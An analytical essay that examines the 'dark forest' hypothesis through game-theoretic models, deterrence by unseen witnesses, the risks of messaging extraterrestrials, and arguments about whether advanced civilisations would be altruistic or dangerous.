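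Every experiment has two civilisations, which reason at one of two levels. At the lower level, a civilisation assumes the other acts at random. At the higher level, it assumes the other reasons at the lower level and works out what the other would do.

When attacking carried no penalty, about a quarter of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilisation attacked on roughly half of its turns. The share rose to about half when attacks earned a reward. Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilisations "always create a war-like universe". This overstates the result, because their selfish civilisations neither gain nor lose anything by attacking, and attacks became rare as soon as they carried any penalty. A real attack would presumably use material or involve risk even if the attacker had no conscience, though Kuusela and Roy expect the amount of material to be negligible.

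In their other experiments, which are closer to Earth's situation, a strong civilisation watches a weaker one that may soon overtake it. Both are reluctant to attack, and lose a tenth of a point if they do. A strong civilisation that reasoned at the higher level, and knew that the other was reluctant too, never attacked. Kuusela and Roy then had it assume a 50 per cent chance that the other had no such reluctance. It now attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs if it thought that the other was more than 75 per cent likely to overtake it, and in at most 6 per cent otherwise. The weaker civilisation also became more cautious, hiding in 31 to 50 per cent of runs, up from at most 8 per cent.

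The margin of error on the attack rates is nearly 25 percentage points either way, so the exact figures mean little. Strikingly, though, attacks did occur, and mostly where the model predicts them. A civilisation that would rather not harm anyone may attack if it expects a rival to overtake it and does not know what the rival wants.

The simulation does not establish how often this would happen between real stars. In it, attacks land instantly at any distance and never fail against a weaker target, so the attacker doesn't risk arriving too late or leaving survivors. Kuusela and Roy stress that their simulated civilisations are rational, cannot communicate and know where all the others are. They think real civilisations might manage a simple message such as "I am not a threat", though by their own reasoning a hostile one could send it too.

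### When hiding always pays

*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) models several situations from Liu's novels as games. In one, the civilisations of Earth and the planet Trisolaris know about each other and know that others may exist. Navarro and Pereau assume that if either reveals its position, the other or some unknown civilisation will destroy it. Dam reports that in this game "remaining hidden is a strictly dominant strategy", which means that hiding is better than revealing oneself whatever the other side does. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the game does not help to establish that broadcasting is fatal.

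Another of their games assumes that many civilisations have discovered a planet and all want it gone, but each could leave the strike to someone else. They find that as the number of civilisations grows, the probability that at least one of them fires approaches 1 − c/v. In games of this kind, c is what a player loses by acting and v is what each player gains if somebody acts. If c is a tenth of v, the probability approaches 90 per cent. Each civilisation becomes less likely to fire as the number grows, but there are more of them that might.

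Dam also quotes a preprint by Kwan Hong Tan, *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (2026), in which a civilisation strikes first if and only if μ is at least C/D. This looks like the ordinary rule for taking precautions, with μ as the probability that the other side is dangerous, C as the cost of striking and D as the damage a strike would prevent. On this reading, if C is a thousandth of D, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough for a civilisation to strike. Tan's second preprint simulates many civilisations that appear and disappear, and treats the dark forest as a phase that occurs under some conditions rather than the universal outcome.

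### Why anyone would be afraid of Earth

All of this assumes that the other side is dangerous, but humanity has no weapon that could hurt anyone around another star. A civilisation far ahead of Earth therefore cannot suffer the −100 in the table at present, and it loses nothing by holding back. It has reason to strike only if it fears what Earth may become, has a weapon that works at interstellar range, and has no easier way to protect itself.

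Earth went from the first radio transmissions to the first nuclear weapons in about fifty years, the time a message takes to travel 50 light years. But advancing quickly would not be enough for Earth to threaten a civilisation a million years ahead. It would have to catch up, which it could do only if the other civilisation had slowed down or stopped. If technology reaches a plateau, as Corbet supposes, humanity might one day equal the other civilisation but could not become vastly stronger.

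A civilisation that expects another to become its equal has a reason to attack while the other is still weak. In one of Ou's simulations, civilisations that reasoned about the danger struck 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times weaker than themselves, but only 1 per cent of those that were about as strong. They did so even when no civilisation started out hostile, because they lost little by destroying weak civilisations that might have grown stronger. First strikes almost stopped when Ou raised the attacker's loss from striking first from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction.

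In Ou's other simulation, civilisations inherited their strategies from survivors instead of reasoning. With the standard settings, the habit of striking died out. Most victims had not yet found the civilisation that struck them, so striking them removed little danger, and failed strikes exposed the attacker.

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe a kind of civilisation that would have more reason to be afraid. It lives on ships that move so close to the speed of light that time aboard runs up to 10,000 times slower than outside. Roughly the whole history of farming on Earth would fit into one year on board, so a planet of farmers could become a rival within months. The ships would also be fragile. A single gram of matter in a ship's path would hit it with the energy of about 200 megatons of explosive, and a much less advanced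 civilisation might be able to put a gram there. Reiss and Feng think that the speed at which rivals could appear and the fragility of the ships together give a strong motive for dark-forest behaviour. This motive applies only to civilisations that live like this, and nobody knows whether there are any.

The weapon is also a problem, mainly because it would take so long to arrive. Like a ship, a projectile sent from 50 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 550 years after the message left Earth. Even one travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive about a century after the message. By then humanity might have defences or large settlements away from Earth, and survivors of a failed attack would have good reason to become the enemy that the attacker feared. Kuusela and Roy mention an earlier argument of this kind by Janne Korhonen. If technology can leap ahead,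 as the case for attacking assumes, then the faster a young civilisation can advance, the more reason others have to strike it, but the less likely the strike is to arrive in time.

Less drastic precautions also seem to be available. A civilisation that can hit a planet from another star can probably put an armed probe in that planet's system. The probe could watch for centuries and attack only if the inhabitants began to build something dangerous, and its attack would then take days or months to arrive. Players in the two-player game and civilisations in Kuusela and Roy's simulation don't have this option. A probe has drawbacks, since its owner would have to trust it to act without instructions, and humans might find it and learn from it. A sufficiently nervous civilisation might prefer to strike at once, but the dark forest argument works only if this preference is common, and Liu's premises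 don't imply that it is.

An attacker would also have to worry about witnesses it has not found. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that discovering one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many unseen ones and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking.

### What it would mean for transmitting

Humanity cannot strike anyone, so at present only the advice to hide has any practical use. Ou gives a condition for when hiding is better than revealing oneself:

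(λ_R − λ_H)(ρ_D − ρ_0)M > B + C

The first bracket is how much broadcasting raises the chance that someone finds us, and the second is how much being found raises the risk of extinction. M is the loss from extinction, B is the benefit of contact and C is the cost of staying hidden. Suppose that a message raises the chance of being found by one in a million, and that being found raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The message then adds one in ten million to the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

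Ou makes M so large that no benefit of contact could outweigh even a tiny increase in risk. Nobody lives by such a rule, and a society that did could hardly start a new line of research. Ou also assumes that contact could only threaten survival, but a reply might help humanity survive some other danger. If M is large but finite, whether contact is worth the risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

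This calculation requires only a few hostile listeners, whether they act out of fear or for some other reason, so the case for hiding holds even if the case for striking fails. But it also depends on silence keeping Earth hidden. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that Liu's argument tacitly assumes that civilisations are naturally hard to see. A reader's comment on *Dark Forest Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that humanity isn't trying to hide and will probably one day build something visible from far away, such as a swarm of collectors around the Sun. A civilisation afraid of future rivals could also strike any planet with oxygen in its air, long before anyone there had built a transmitter.

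If the premises hold, sending a friendly greeting is a bad idea. It would tell the listener where Earth is and roughly how advanced its technology is, without showing that humanity is harmless. Replying to a signal would carry the same risk. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that even revealing another civilisation's location would be dangerous, because anyone who knew it could easily make contact. On their view, astronomers who only listen could still endanger Earth by publishing what they find.

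## How unseen witnesses change the case for striking

The two-player game contains only the attacker and its target, but a real attacker could not be sure that nobody else was watching. Even a thorough search could miss a civilisation that hides well. It would also miss a recent one, since the signal from a transmitter switched on 200 years ago at a distance of 300 light years will not arrive for another century. Liu's premises make this worse, because if the survivors are all hiding, the attacker has not found most of the civilisations that might see an attack. Even so, Dam compared sixteen treatments of striking first, and ten of them assume that all the players are known.

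The danger of sending signals depends on how listeners respond, and a listener that wanted to strike Earth might not dare to if others could be watching.

An attacker could make a strike hard to trace, but it could never be certain that nobody had traced it. If a million-tonne projectile hit a planet at a tenth of the speed of light and all its energy came out as light within one second, a host star like the Sun would seem to brighten by about 0.1 per cent. A good telescope might detect that if it happened to be pointing that way, but the witness would still have to rule out an asteroid and work out who was responsible. The launch takes at least as much energy as the impact releases and could also give the attacker away, though a careful attacker would launch from somewhere other than its home.

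### The chance of being punished

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses the Cold War to examine the problem. In 1954, an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Much as in the dark forest argument, the reasoning was that war would come eventually, so it was better to fight while the enemy was weak. Korhonen thinks that fear of retaliation was a major reason, though not the only one, why no such war took place. Some Soviet warheads would have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

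For an interstellar attacker to escape punishment, four things have to go right. It must identify every target that matters, hit them all, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and there must be no other civilisation able and willing to act against it. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the result from one:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no other civilisation responds)

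If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the product is 0.815 and the chance of punishment is about 19 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance of punishment rises to about 34 per cent.

Korhonen doubts that an attacker could be even this confident, partly because its information would be old. A million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. By then, the victim might no longer be confined to one planet. If civilisations are close enough together for an attack to arrive quickly, there are probably many of them, and therefore many possible witnesses.

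Survivors are another danger to the attacker. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, increasing by 1 per cent a year, could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years; 700 requires growth of 2 per cent. Either period would be a short respite for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. The witnesses might include colonies of the victim, or of the attacker's own species, which would have good reason to fear a relative that exterminates its neighbours.

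The figures of 95 and 90 per cent are illustrations, and Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether an attacker could reach them. The first three look too low for an attack on Earth today. Almost all humans live on one planet, whose position can be predicted centuries ahead, and they have no weapon that could reach another star. If each of those three figures is 99 per cent and the chance that no one else responds is 95 per cent, the chance of punishment falls to about 8 per cent.

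Multiplying the four probabilities is correct if each is the chance of a step succeeding once the earlier ones have, such as the chance of hitting the targets once the attacker has identified them. Otherwise it is correct only if the four are independent, which is doubtful because an attacker with excellent telescopes probably has excellent weapons too. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the risk of punishment can be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all the failures happen together, to 20 per cent, if no two ever do. Korhonen's 19 per cent is near the top of that range.

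A more serious weakness is that the formula counts the attacker as punished whenever it fails to finish off the victim. Survivors might not know who attacked them, or might decide that hiding was safer than revenge. Korhonen concedes that they might never be able or willing to retaliate, but argues that the attacker could not rule out retaliation. If only one such failure in ten led to effective retaliation, the 19 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent, and most of that would come from the chance that another civilisation responds.

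To estimate the fourth probability, the attacker would need to know how many civilisations it has failed to find. Suppose that each of them has one chance in a thousand of noticing the strike, tracing it and acting. If there are fifty, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it, but if there are a thousand, the chance falls to 37 per cent. If there are none, it has nothing to fear from witnesses.

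### How much punishment is enough

Korhonen takes a benchmark from nuclear strategy, where one analysis judged that being able to hit ten cities was enough to deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people. From this and lower estimates, he suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything a civilisation has might deter it. A 19 per cent chance of total destruction would be an expected loss of 19 per cent, well above that range, though the benchmark assumes that extraterrestrials are about as cautious as nuclear powers.

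The benchmark also leaves out what the attacker fears will happen if it waits, which the model in *Dark Forest Theory* includes. For a weapon that takes few resources to use and works 98 per cent of the time, the threshold for striking was a 2 per cent chance that the other side would attack. If the strike also carries a chance w of fatal punishment by witnesses, the threshold rises by roughly w divided by the weapon's reliability. A 5 per cent chance of punishment raises it to about 7 per cent, and a 19 per cent chance to about 21. Even a small chance of punishment can therefore restrain a civilisation that sees only a slight risk of attack, but not one that is almost certain an attack is coming.

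Ou's simulations show a similar effect. In one simulation, civilisations reasoned about the danger, and those that were not hostile struck 36 per cent of the civilisations they found. This fell to 14 per cent when Ou made strikes more likely to expose the attacker to everyone else, with a 60 per cent chance of exposure. In the other, civilisations inherited their habits, and striking survived only if 30 per cent of civilisations were hostile, 95 per cent of strikes succeeded and nobody else could see the strikes.

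### Hiding without striking

Chao Yu had already revised Liu's rule along these lines in *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), which recommends "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks" and drops the advice to destroy any civilisation one finds. In Yu's version of the forest, a hunter comes across a child. Shooting the child removes a possible future rival, but more skilled hunters may hear the shot and come looking for the shooter. An attacker cannot be sure that no more advanced civilisation is watching, so Yu thinks it is safest to have as little contact with others as possible.

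Liu's hunters shoot because they fear unknown civilisations, but Yu argues that this fear is a reason not to shoot. A recent paper cited by Ou adds that striking everyone one finds stops being an equilibrium if unseen civilisations can notice a strike more easily than they can find a hidden civilisation. A hidden civilisation that strikes under that condition gives up some of its concealment to remove one possible threat.

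A strike would not necessarily reveal the attacker's position. A civilisation that has surrounded its star with solar collectors is already conspicuous, so a strike would not give away its location, although it would show others that it was dangerous. A civilisation with weapons far from home might also strike without revealing where it lives. Yu's advice to leave a young civilisation alone also carries a risk, because that civilisation could grow more capable and find the one that spared it.

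If most civilisations followed Yu's advice not to strike, Earth would be safer than in Liu's forest, even after someone had found it. Hiding would then protect Earth only from the civilisations that strike anyway, so it gains less by hiding the stronger Yu's case is.

### What finding one neighbour would imply

Jebari and Asker use unseen civilisations to answer the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis described. They argue that if humanity discovered a civilisation nearby, this would suggest that many more existed unobserved, and that some mechanism was keeping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, each could expect the other to hold back, and neither would have to strike first out of fear.

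The inference from one nearby civilisation to many in the galaxy is fairly strong. Korhonen models the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, with the volume of about 15 million spheres 50 light years in radius. If civilisations are scattered at random, the galaxy would need roughly 770,000 of them to give even a 5 per cent chance of one within 50 light years of Earth. Finding one that close would therefore be very unlikely if civilisations were rare. But they may not be scattered at random. The neighbour could be one colony of a single expanding civilisation, or it could have moved here because it was interested in Earth. Either would explain its presence without many independent witnesses.

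It is harder to infer from the existence of many civilisations that some mechanism prevents attacks. Humanity's survival is weak evidence for such a mechanism, because nobody would be here to discuss it if someone had destroyed Earth long ago. Humanity has also had radio for only about a century, so an attack prompted by its signals might not have had time to arrive. The neighbour's survival is better evidence, since humans could have existed whether or not the neighbour had survived.

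Hiding could also explain why so many civilisations had survived. But two civilisations that had just found each other would have lost that protection. How humanity found the neighbour would therefore matter. If it had been easy to detect for thousands of years and nobody had attacked it, being visible would seem fairly safe, at least for a civilisation of its strength. If it had been hiding and astronomers had found it by luck, its survival would be little evidence of what happens to visible civilisations.

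Jebari and Asker do not specify the mechanism. Fear of witnesses would protect Earth only if witnesses could see what happened here. If weapons seldom worked across interstellar distances, everyone would be protected. Earth would be exposed, however, if civilisations spared only neighbours strong enough to hit back.

Their argument does not yet apply to humanity, which has found nobody, but it would apply to a civilisation that received a message from Earth. Having just discovered a neighbour, that civilisation should suspect, by the same reasoning, that there are many others and that attacking is unusual. It would hold back only if it found this convincing enough to overcome its fear.

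### A list that is never complete

Dam asks how far the best way to treat a known civilisation remains the best when there may be others. He calls a roster of civilisations "open" if nobody can know that their own list of those around them is complete. In his model, civilisation A has located civilisation B nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. A wants to last as long as possible, so it judges each option by the average number of time steps it would survive to begin.

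In his main example, A knows that B will attack it in every step after the first. B's attacks destroy A 99 per cent of the time, while A's strikes destroy B 90 per cent of the time. A also has a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes in each step. The example runs for three steps:

| A's chance of existing at the start of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if it strikes B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
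| if it does neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

With nobody else present, striking is better for A by about 0.72 of a step. But an unseen civilisation, C, could reverse this result. Suppose C destroys B in the first step whatever A does, then attacks A if A struck B and protects A otherwise. If C's efforts almost always succeed, A can expect about 1.9 steps if it strikes and about 2.8 if it does nothing, so striking is worse by about 0.9 of a step.

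Let w be the probability that A gives to an unseen civilisation acting in this way. Striking is still better on average if 0.72(1 − w) is greater than 0.9w, so w must be less than 0.445. This C is the least favourable case for striking. So if w is instead the probability that an unseen civilisation acts at all, A should strike whenever w is at or below 0.445, whatever else it believes. Above 0.445, the choice depends on A's other beliefs.

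The threshold is below one half for every course, including collaboration, as long as an unseen civilisation may be close enough to respond by the next step. Whatever advantage B's behaviour gives one course over another, an unseen civilisation could outweigh it by attacking A if it takes the first course and helping A if it takes the second. The only exception is when A knows that every other course would destroy it.

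When the example is extended to two hundred steps after the first, the threshold for striking falls to 0.039. Striking gains A only about seven steps on average, because A faces a 10 per cent risk in every step and would probably not last long anyway. A protector who made A almost certain to survive each step could give it nearly 180 more steps. The threshold falls so steeply only because such a protector might exist. If no unseen civilisation would help A, the threshold is 0.471 in the short example and 0.474 over two hundred steps.

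The thresholds also depend on how quickly an unseen civilisation can respond. In a version with six steps after the first, the threshold is 0.398 if a response can arrive in the next step, but 0.768 if it takes five steps. To use the higher figure, A would have to assume that there is no unseen civilisation nearby, which it cannot know.

Striking may still be best for A at a probability much higher than 0.445 if A thinks that unseen civilisations will probably behave the same way whatever it does, so 0.445 should not be read as the level of risk at which A should stop attacking. The same reasoning limits any argument for peace that considers only B. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course".

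Being seen can even help an attacker. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals A to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A stronger enemy already knew where A was but has only one attack to make. It now thinks A is less likely to survive long enough to be worth attacking, so it uses its attack elsewhere. On average, A lasts 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it takes no action. The sequence is contrived, but it shows that Korhonen and Yu need witnesses that not only exist but are more likely to punish an attacker than to spare or help it.

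Dam's theorem concerns striking and does not bear directly on signalling. In it, A has already found B, and broadcasting to strangers is not one of A's three options. If Earth sent a message, its position would be closer to B's. A listener could not justify destroying Earth just by showing that Earth might become dangerous, because the listener would also have to consider who else might act.

### What remains of the case for hiding

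Korhonen sees all this as grounds for "cautious optimism" about METI. He argues that a civilisation not far ahead of humanity would probably be afraid to attack, and that an invulnerable one would have little reason to. He adds that a civilisation could be stronger than it looks. A sixteenth-century captain who saw sails off a modern beach might think his galleon could defeat anyone there, not knowing that the boats were for pleasure. A fearful civilisation might suspect that a clumsy radio greeting was bait, sent by someone much more powerful to see who would attack. Korhonen worries more about starships than messages, since a one-tonne probe that hit a planet at half the speed of light would release over 3,000 megatons.

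Deterrence would not stop every attacker. Korhonen allows that a civilisation might consider it a sacred duty to eliminate others whatever the risk, or might have impenetrable defences. An attacker might also misjudge its chances, and a witness that punished it centuries later would not help Earth.

Ou argues that the case for hiding becomes stronger as the number of civilisations grows, because each one is another potential attacker. Each is also a potential witness to an attack, so a larger number gives civilisations that weigh the risk more reason to hold back. It also means more civilisations that would attack regardless of the risk, because they are reckless or invulnerable. The danger of being found could therefore rise or fall as the number grows, depending on how common such civilisations are.

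The earlier example, in which a message added one in ten million to the risk of extinction, assumed that being found raised that risk by ten percentage points. If witnesses deterred nine out of ten would-be attackers, being found would raise it by only one point, and the message would cause 80 expected deaths instead of 800. Hiding would still prevent those deaths if it worked, but the case for it would depend on the few attackers that witnesses could not deter.

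## Altruism, and why kindness need not be safe

Hiding from attackers also means hiding from anyone who would help. So what humanity loses by keeping quiet depends partly on how likely a civilisation is to help a stranger at some sacrifice to itself. Brin complains that SETI astronomers tend to assume such kindness, while biologists, who know how rare it is in nature, do not.

### What counts as altruism

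People use the word altruism for three kinds of behaviour. The most common in nature is help for relatives. According to a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours such help when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the loss to the helper, and r measures how closely the two are related (1/2 for a parent and child, 1/4 for an uncle and nephew). Selection therefore favours an uncle's sacrifice if his nephew gains more than four times what the uncle loses. Between humans and extraterrestrials r is zero, so under this rule selection could not favour their helping us, however much we benefited.

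Reciprocity, or giving help in expectation of a return, can work between strangers, but only if the help is returned. As the science writer Keith Cooper says in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a civilisation that sent help to another star might wait centuries or millennia for a reply that never came.

From here on, altruism means helping others without getting anything in return. Cooper thinks astrophysicists often confuse it with "being nice". A civilisation could be gentle and good-natured without helping strangers.

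Some generosity also depends on the threat of punishment. Brin cites experiments in which players gang up on anyone who plays selfishly, even though they lose something by punishing and gain nothing. Extraterrestrials who share with each other because they would be punished for not sharing would not have that reason to be generous to Earth, which cannot punish them.

### Whether only the peaceful last

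Sagan's argument that quarrelsome civilisations destroy themselves came out of the Cold War, when humanity seemed quite likely to destroy itself. He hoped contact would show that a civilisation can survive its "technological adolescence", and argued in the magazine Cosmic Search that one message would be enough to prove it. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he calls it "pointless to worry" about the intentions of an advanced civilisation, because lasting so long probably means that its members "have learned to live with themselves and others". He suspected that the fear came from humanity's guilt about its own conquests.

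Statistically, the argument is fairly strong. Suppose equal numbers of peaceful and quarrelsome civilisations arise, and each quarrelsome one has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each century, while the peaceful ones have no such risk. After 100,000 years, only about one in 23,000 of the quarrelsome civilisations would be left.

But a civilisation can stop fighting itself without becoming kind. One state might conquer all the others. Cooper suggests that a dictatorship might keep the peace on a planet where nobody was free. A species might also settle so many worlds that no single war could destroy it. If one in ten of the quarrelsome civilisations avoided destroying themselves in these ways, they would make up about 9 per cent of the old civilisations in the example, and they would have learned nothing about how to treat strangers.

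Sagan's filter acts mainly on how the members of a civilisation treat each other. Cooper points out that a civilisation could be at peace with its own kind and hostile to life everywhere else. The filter also does not remove civilisations that expand without aggression, like Brin's rabbits. For it to remove civilisations that attack outsiders, somebody stronger would have to punish them. That would require witnesses, whose existence an attacker can never rule out.

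In *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*, Albert Harrison, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, draws on the behaviour of states to argue that most advanced civilisations are probably peaceful. He cites simulations by the political scientists Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll, in which states that never started wars but joined defensive alliances outlasted belligerent, opportunistic ones. He adds that liberal democracies tend to avoid war and that large powers on Earth seem to be giving up war with each other. He allows that humanity might still meet a dangerous civilisation.

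The simulations are better evidence than an analogy with any one conquest, because they do not depend on the accidents of a particular history. However, the survivors in them had allies, who must arrive in time to help. Harrison's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which a coalition reversed in about seven months. Across 50 light years, the call for help alone would take 50 years, and a fleet would probably take centuries more. Earth also has no allies. And a state that survives by never starting a war may also never give aid to others.

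Harrison expects civilisations to form a "Galactic Club", a phrase he takes from the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell. The club would probably keep order by releasing useful information to members in good standing and withholding it from those who refused to cooperate. Its members might make pleasant neighbours, but they would be practising reciprocity rather than altruism.

### Wealth and sympathy

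Harrison also argues from abundance, borrowing Freeman Dyson's point that defending territory did little harm when people were few, became dangerous as they filled the planet, and will become harmless again in space, where there is room for everybody. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the limits to growth. If civilisations that expand exponentially tend to collapse, those that remain will mostly have learned to live sustainably and will have little need for Earth's resources.

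This is a better explanation of tolerance than of help. Baum and colleagues distinguish people who protect an ecosystem because they depend on it from people who protect it for its own sake. Either attitude would make a civilisation careful with its own planet, but only the second requires it to care about anything other than itself.

Abundance would certainly make giving easy. A civilisation that commanded the whole output of a star like the Sun could run a one-gigawatt transmitter on about three parts in a billion billion of its power. The same share of humanity's power would be some fifty millionths of a watt. Almost any goodwill would be enough to motivate so small a gift, but the civilisation would still need to have some. Rich countries today are far wealthier than they were in the past, yet they give well under 1 per cent of their income in foreign aid.

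Brin uses stranded whales to illustrate what else altruism requires. Many people now rush to save whales stranded on a beach, but for most of history they would have come for the meat. Brin attributes the change to satiation and education. People no longer need to eat whales, and they know enough about them to feel for them as fellow mammals. Having enough to eat explains why people don't butcher the whales, but it takes sympathy to explain why they come to help. Brin adds a cultural readiness to include outsiders, which he thinks not every society shares.

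People's concern for whales is probably the best evidence that moral concern can extend to another species. Whales are too distantly related to humans for Hamilton's rule to explain it, and they cannot repay anybody. But the concern is very selective. Most people who would help a whale also eat chickens, and humans kill more than 70 billion of them a year.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that humans are becoming less violent and more empathic, but a similar trend in older civilisations might not protect outsiders. Turchin, in *Aliens*, accepts that a person's chance of dying at another's hands has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He attributes the fall to growth in the groups within which people cooperate. Large societies suppressed violence among their own members, while wars between societies grew bigger, though they killed a smaller share of the population.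 Outsiders gained much less than insiders, and wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been the most likely to end in atrocity or genocide. Killers usually have to persuade themselves that their victims are not really human. Turchin notes that neither humans nor extraterrestrials would need such persuasion to kill the other, because they would not belong to the same species.

Turchin's pattern concerns peoples already at war, so it does not show that contact would lead to war. But it does undermine the inference that a society with a falling murder rate will be kind to strangers.

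### The morals of lions

Brin also asks what morality would look like if lions had become intelligent, or tigers, which are solitary and suspicious. Male bears habitually kill cubs. Intelligent bears might come to see this as a sin and preach restraint, or they might write great literature about its beauty. Humans have celebrated habits just as bloody, and Brin gives the religious rites of the Aztecs as an example. He suspects that the human taste for altruism is a quirk of descent from sociable, cooperative apes.

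Other animals do seem more violent than humans. *Xenology* quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote that lions, hyenas and langur monkeys fight to the death, kill infants and eat each other at rates far above those in human societies. Perhaps animals like these could never cooperate well enough to build a radio telescope. If so, the civilisations that exist would be more sociable than Brin's question implies, at least among themselves. Cooper imagines a hostile planet where species survive by working together, and doubts that evolutionary habits would matter much to minds that were no longer biological.

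Brin himself allows that extraterrestrials might be altruistic. New kinds of order can appear as a system grows more complex, and he suggests this may help explain why the most complex society on Earth has turned altruism from a rarity into an ideal. This is only one society, though, and the ideal is recent. Humans are occasionally altruistic, so altruistic civilisations are possible, but none of these arguments establishes that they are common.

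### Teaching and watching

A civilisation that cares about humanity might decide to teach us. Baum and colleagues suggest that its first message might explain how to avoid technological catastrophe.

Harrison lists several ways such generosity could go wrong. The teacher might select what it sent to suit its own purposes, or a government on Earth might decide what the public could see. So much information might arrive that people missed the warnings in it. New technology might arrive before the laws and habits needed to live with it, as it often has. It might also have effects nobody foresaw, as when silver and gold from the Americas caused inflation that weakened Spain. People might stop inventing things for themselves. Harrison thinks an experienced teacher would know how to reduce some of these risks, and he takes comfort from Japan, which adopted Western technology in the nineteenth century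 and remained recognisably Japanese.

Brin worries about a more drastic case, in which someone sends simple instructions for making antimatter out of household materials. Even if 99.9 per cent of people behaved responsibly, about eight million would not.

A civilisation that wanted to teach humans might also force them to comply. Turchin imagines visitors so appalled by poverty that they forcibly redistribute income, or so appalled by how humans treat their planet that they cut the population to a sustainable 500 million, which would mean getting rid of about fifteen in every sixteen people.

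A civilisation that foresaw all this might prefer to watch without interfering. The astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973 that extraterrestrials treat Earth like a wildlife reserve, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Baum and colleagues suggest that the watchers might reveal themselves when humanity passes some milestone, such as starting a messaging programme, achieving international unity or learning to live sustainably.

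The usual objection is that everybody would have to obey the rule, and a single dissenting civilisation, or a faction within one, could break it. Harrison replies that societies are not free agents. A dominant coalition in Earth's part of the galaxy could keep the others out. One very old civilisation might also have set the rule before the others arose. Either is possible, but the hypothesis then depends on effective enforcement as well as kind watchers.

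How kind this would be is also debatable. Such watchers would have observed the Black Death and both world wars without helping. They might have thought that interfering would do more harm in the long run, but people on Earth could not tell their restraint from indifference.

### Kindness to something else on Earth

A benevolent civilisation might not put humans first. Baum and colleagues describe universalists, who promote whatever they value wherever it occurs, and who might value ecosystems. Such a civilisation would see one species rapidly destroying Earth's rich collection of living things. If it thought humanity could not be persuaded to change, it might conclude that the planet would be better off with far fewer humans, or none. Baum and colleagues point out that some humans have argued the same on ethical grounds, so intelligent beings can hold this view.

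A civilisation that values other civilisations might also attack. It would want humanity to survive, other things being equal, but it might conclude from humanity's behaviour on Earth that humanity would threaten others in the galaxy. It would then have a reason to strike pre-emptively to protect them, and to do so early, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Fear of punishment, which might restrain a selfish attacker, would be less of a deterrent, because a civilisation that gave its own survival no special weight might accept the risk for the sake of the others.

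Both scenarios assume that destroying humanity would be the best remedy available. A projectile from another star would wreck the ecosystems it was meant to save. A civilisation able to remove humans and leave the forests standing could presumably do something milder, such as issuing a warning. A ship would also probably take centuries to arrive, by which time humans might have repaired the ecosystems or already destroyed them. The danger is greatest if the civilisation already has a probe nearby, and in that case it doesn't need a message from Earth to know what is happening here.

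Baum and colleagues say it may be unwise to send a record of Earth's recent atmosphere, which would show the rapid rise in carbon dioxide, or to advertise the loss of species. They also advise against denying the damage, because a civilisation with good telescopes might detect the lie.

### Fighting over the gift

Contact with an entirely benevolent civilisation could still end in disaster because of what people did to each other. Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired American general, made this argument with his colleague John Traphagan in 2020. In his summary of it, *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020), Wisian imagines a signal that brings revolutionary science and technology. Any great power would want this for itself and would fear its rivals getting it first, and a more generous signal would give them more to fight over. He reckons that only about a dozen facilities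 in the world could exchange messages with another star. The American-led coalition chose to attack far more sites than that in Iraq, so a government might think it feasible to seize or destroy them all. The result could be "the first information-driven world war".

Wisian and Traphagan apply this to SETI as well as METI, since a signal found by listening could set off the same struggle. Gough (2022) quotes their claim of "a measurable risk of conflict" in *How should the world's governments respond if we detect an alien civilization?*, but nobody has measured that risk. Wisian and Traphagan recommend guarding radio telescopes much as governments guard nuclear power stations. Wisian also proposes binding treaties and international facilities, with data that no single country could cut off.

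Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that no country could keep such a signal to itself. Finding a signal takes a large, versatile telescope, but once astronomers know the direction and frequency, a much simpler receiver will usually do. Many existing satellite dishes could work, and a suitable set-up might cost from tens of thousands to a few million dollars. The spread of a radio beam also supports their argument. At a wavelength of 21 centimetres, a beam from a transmitter a kilometre wide would, after 50 light years, be hundreds of times wider than the distance from Earth to the Sun, so it could not reach one country and miss another.

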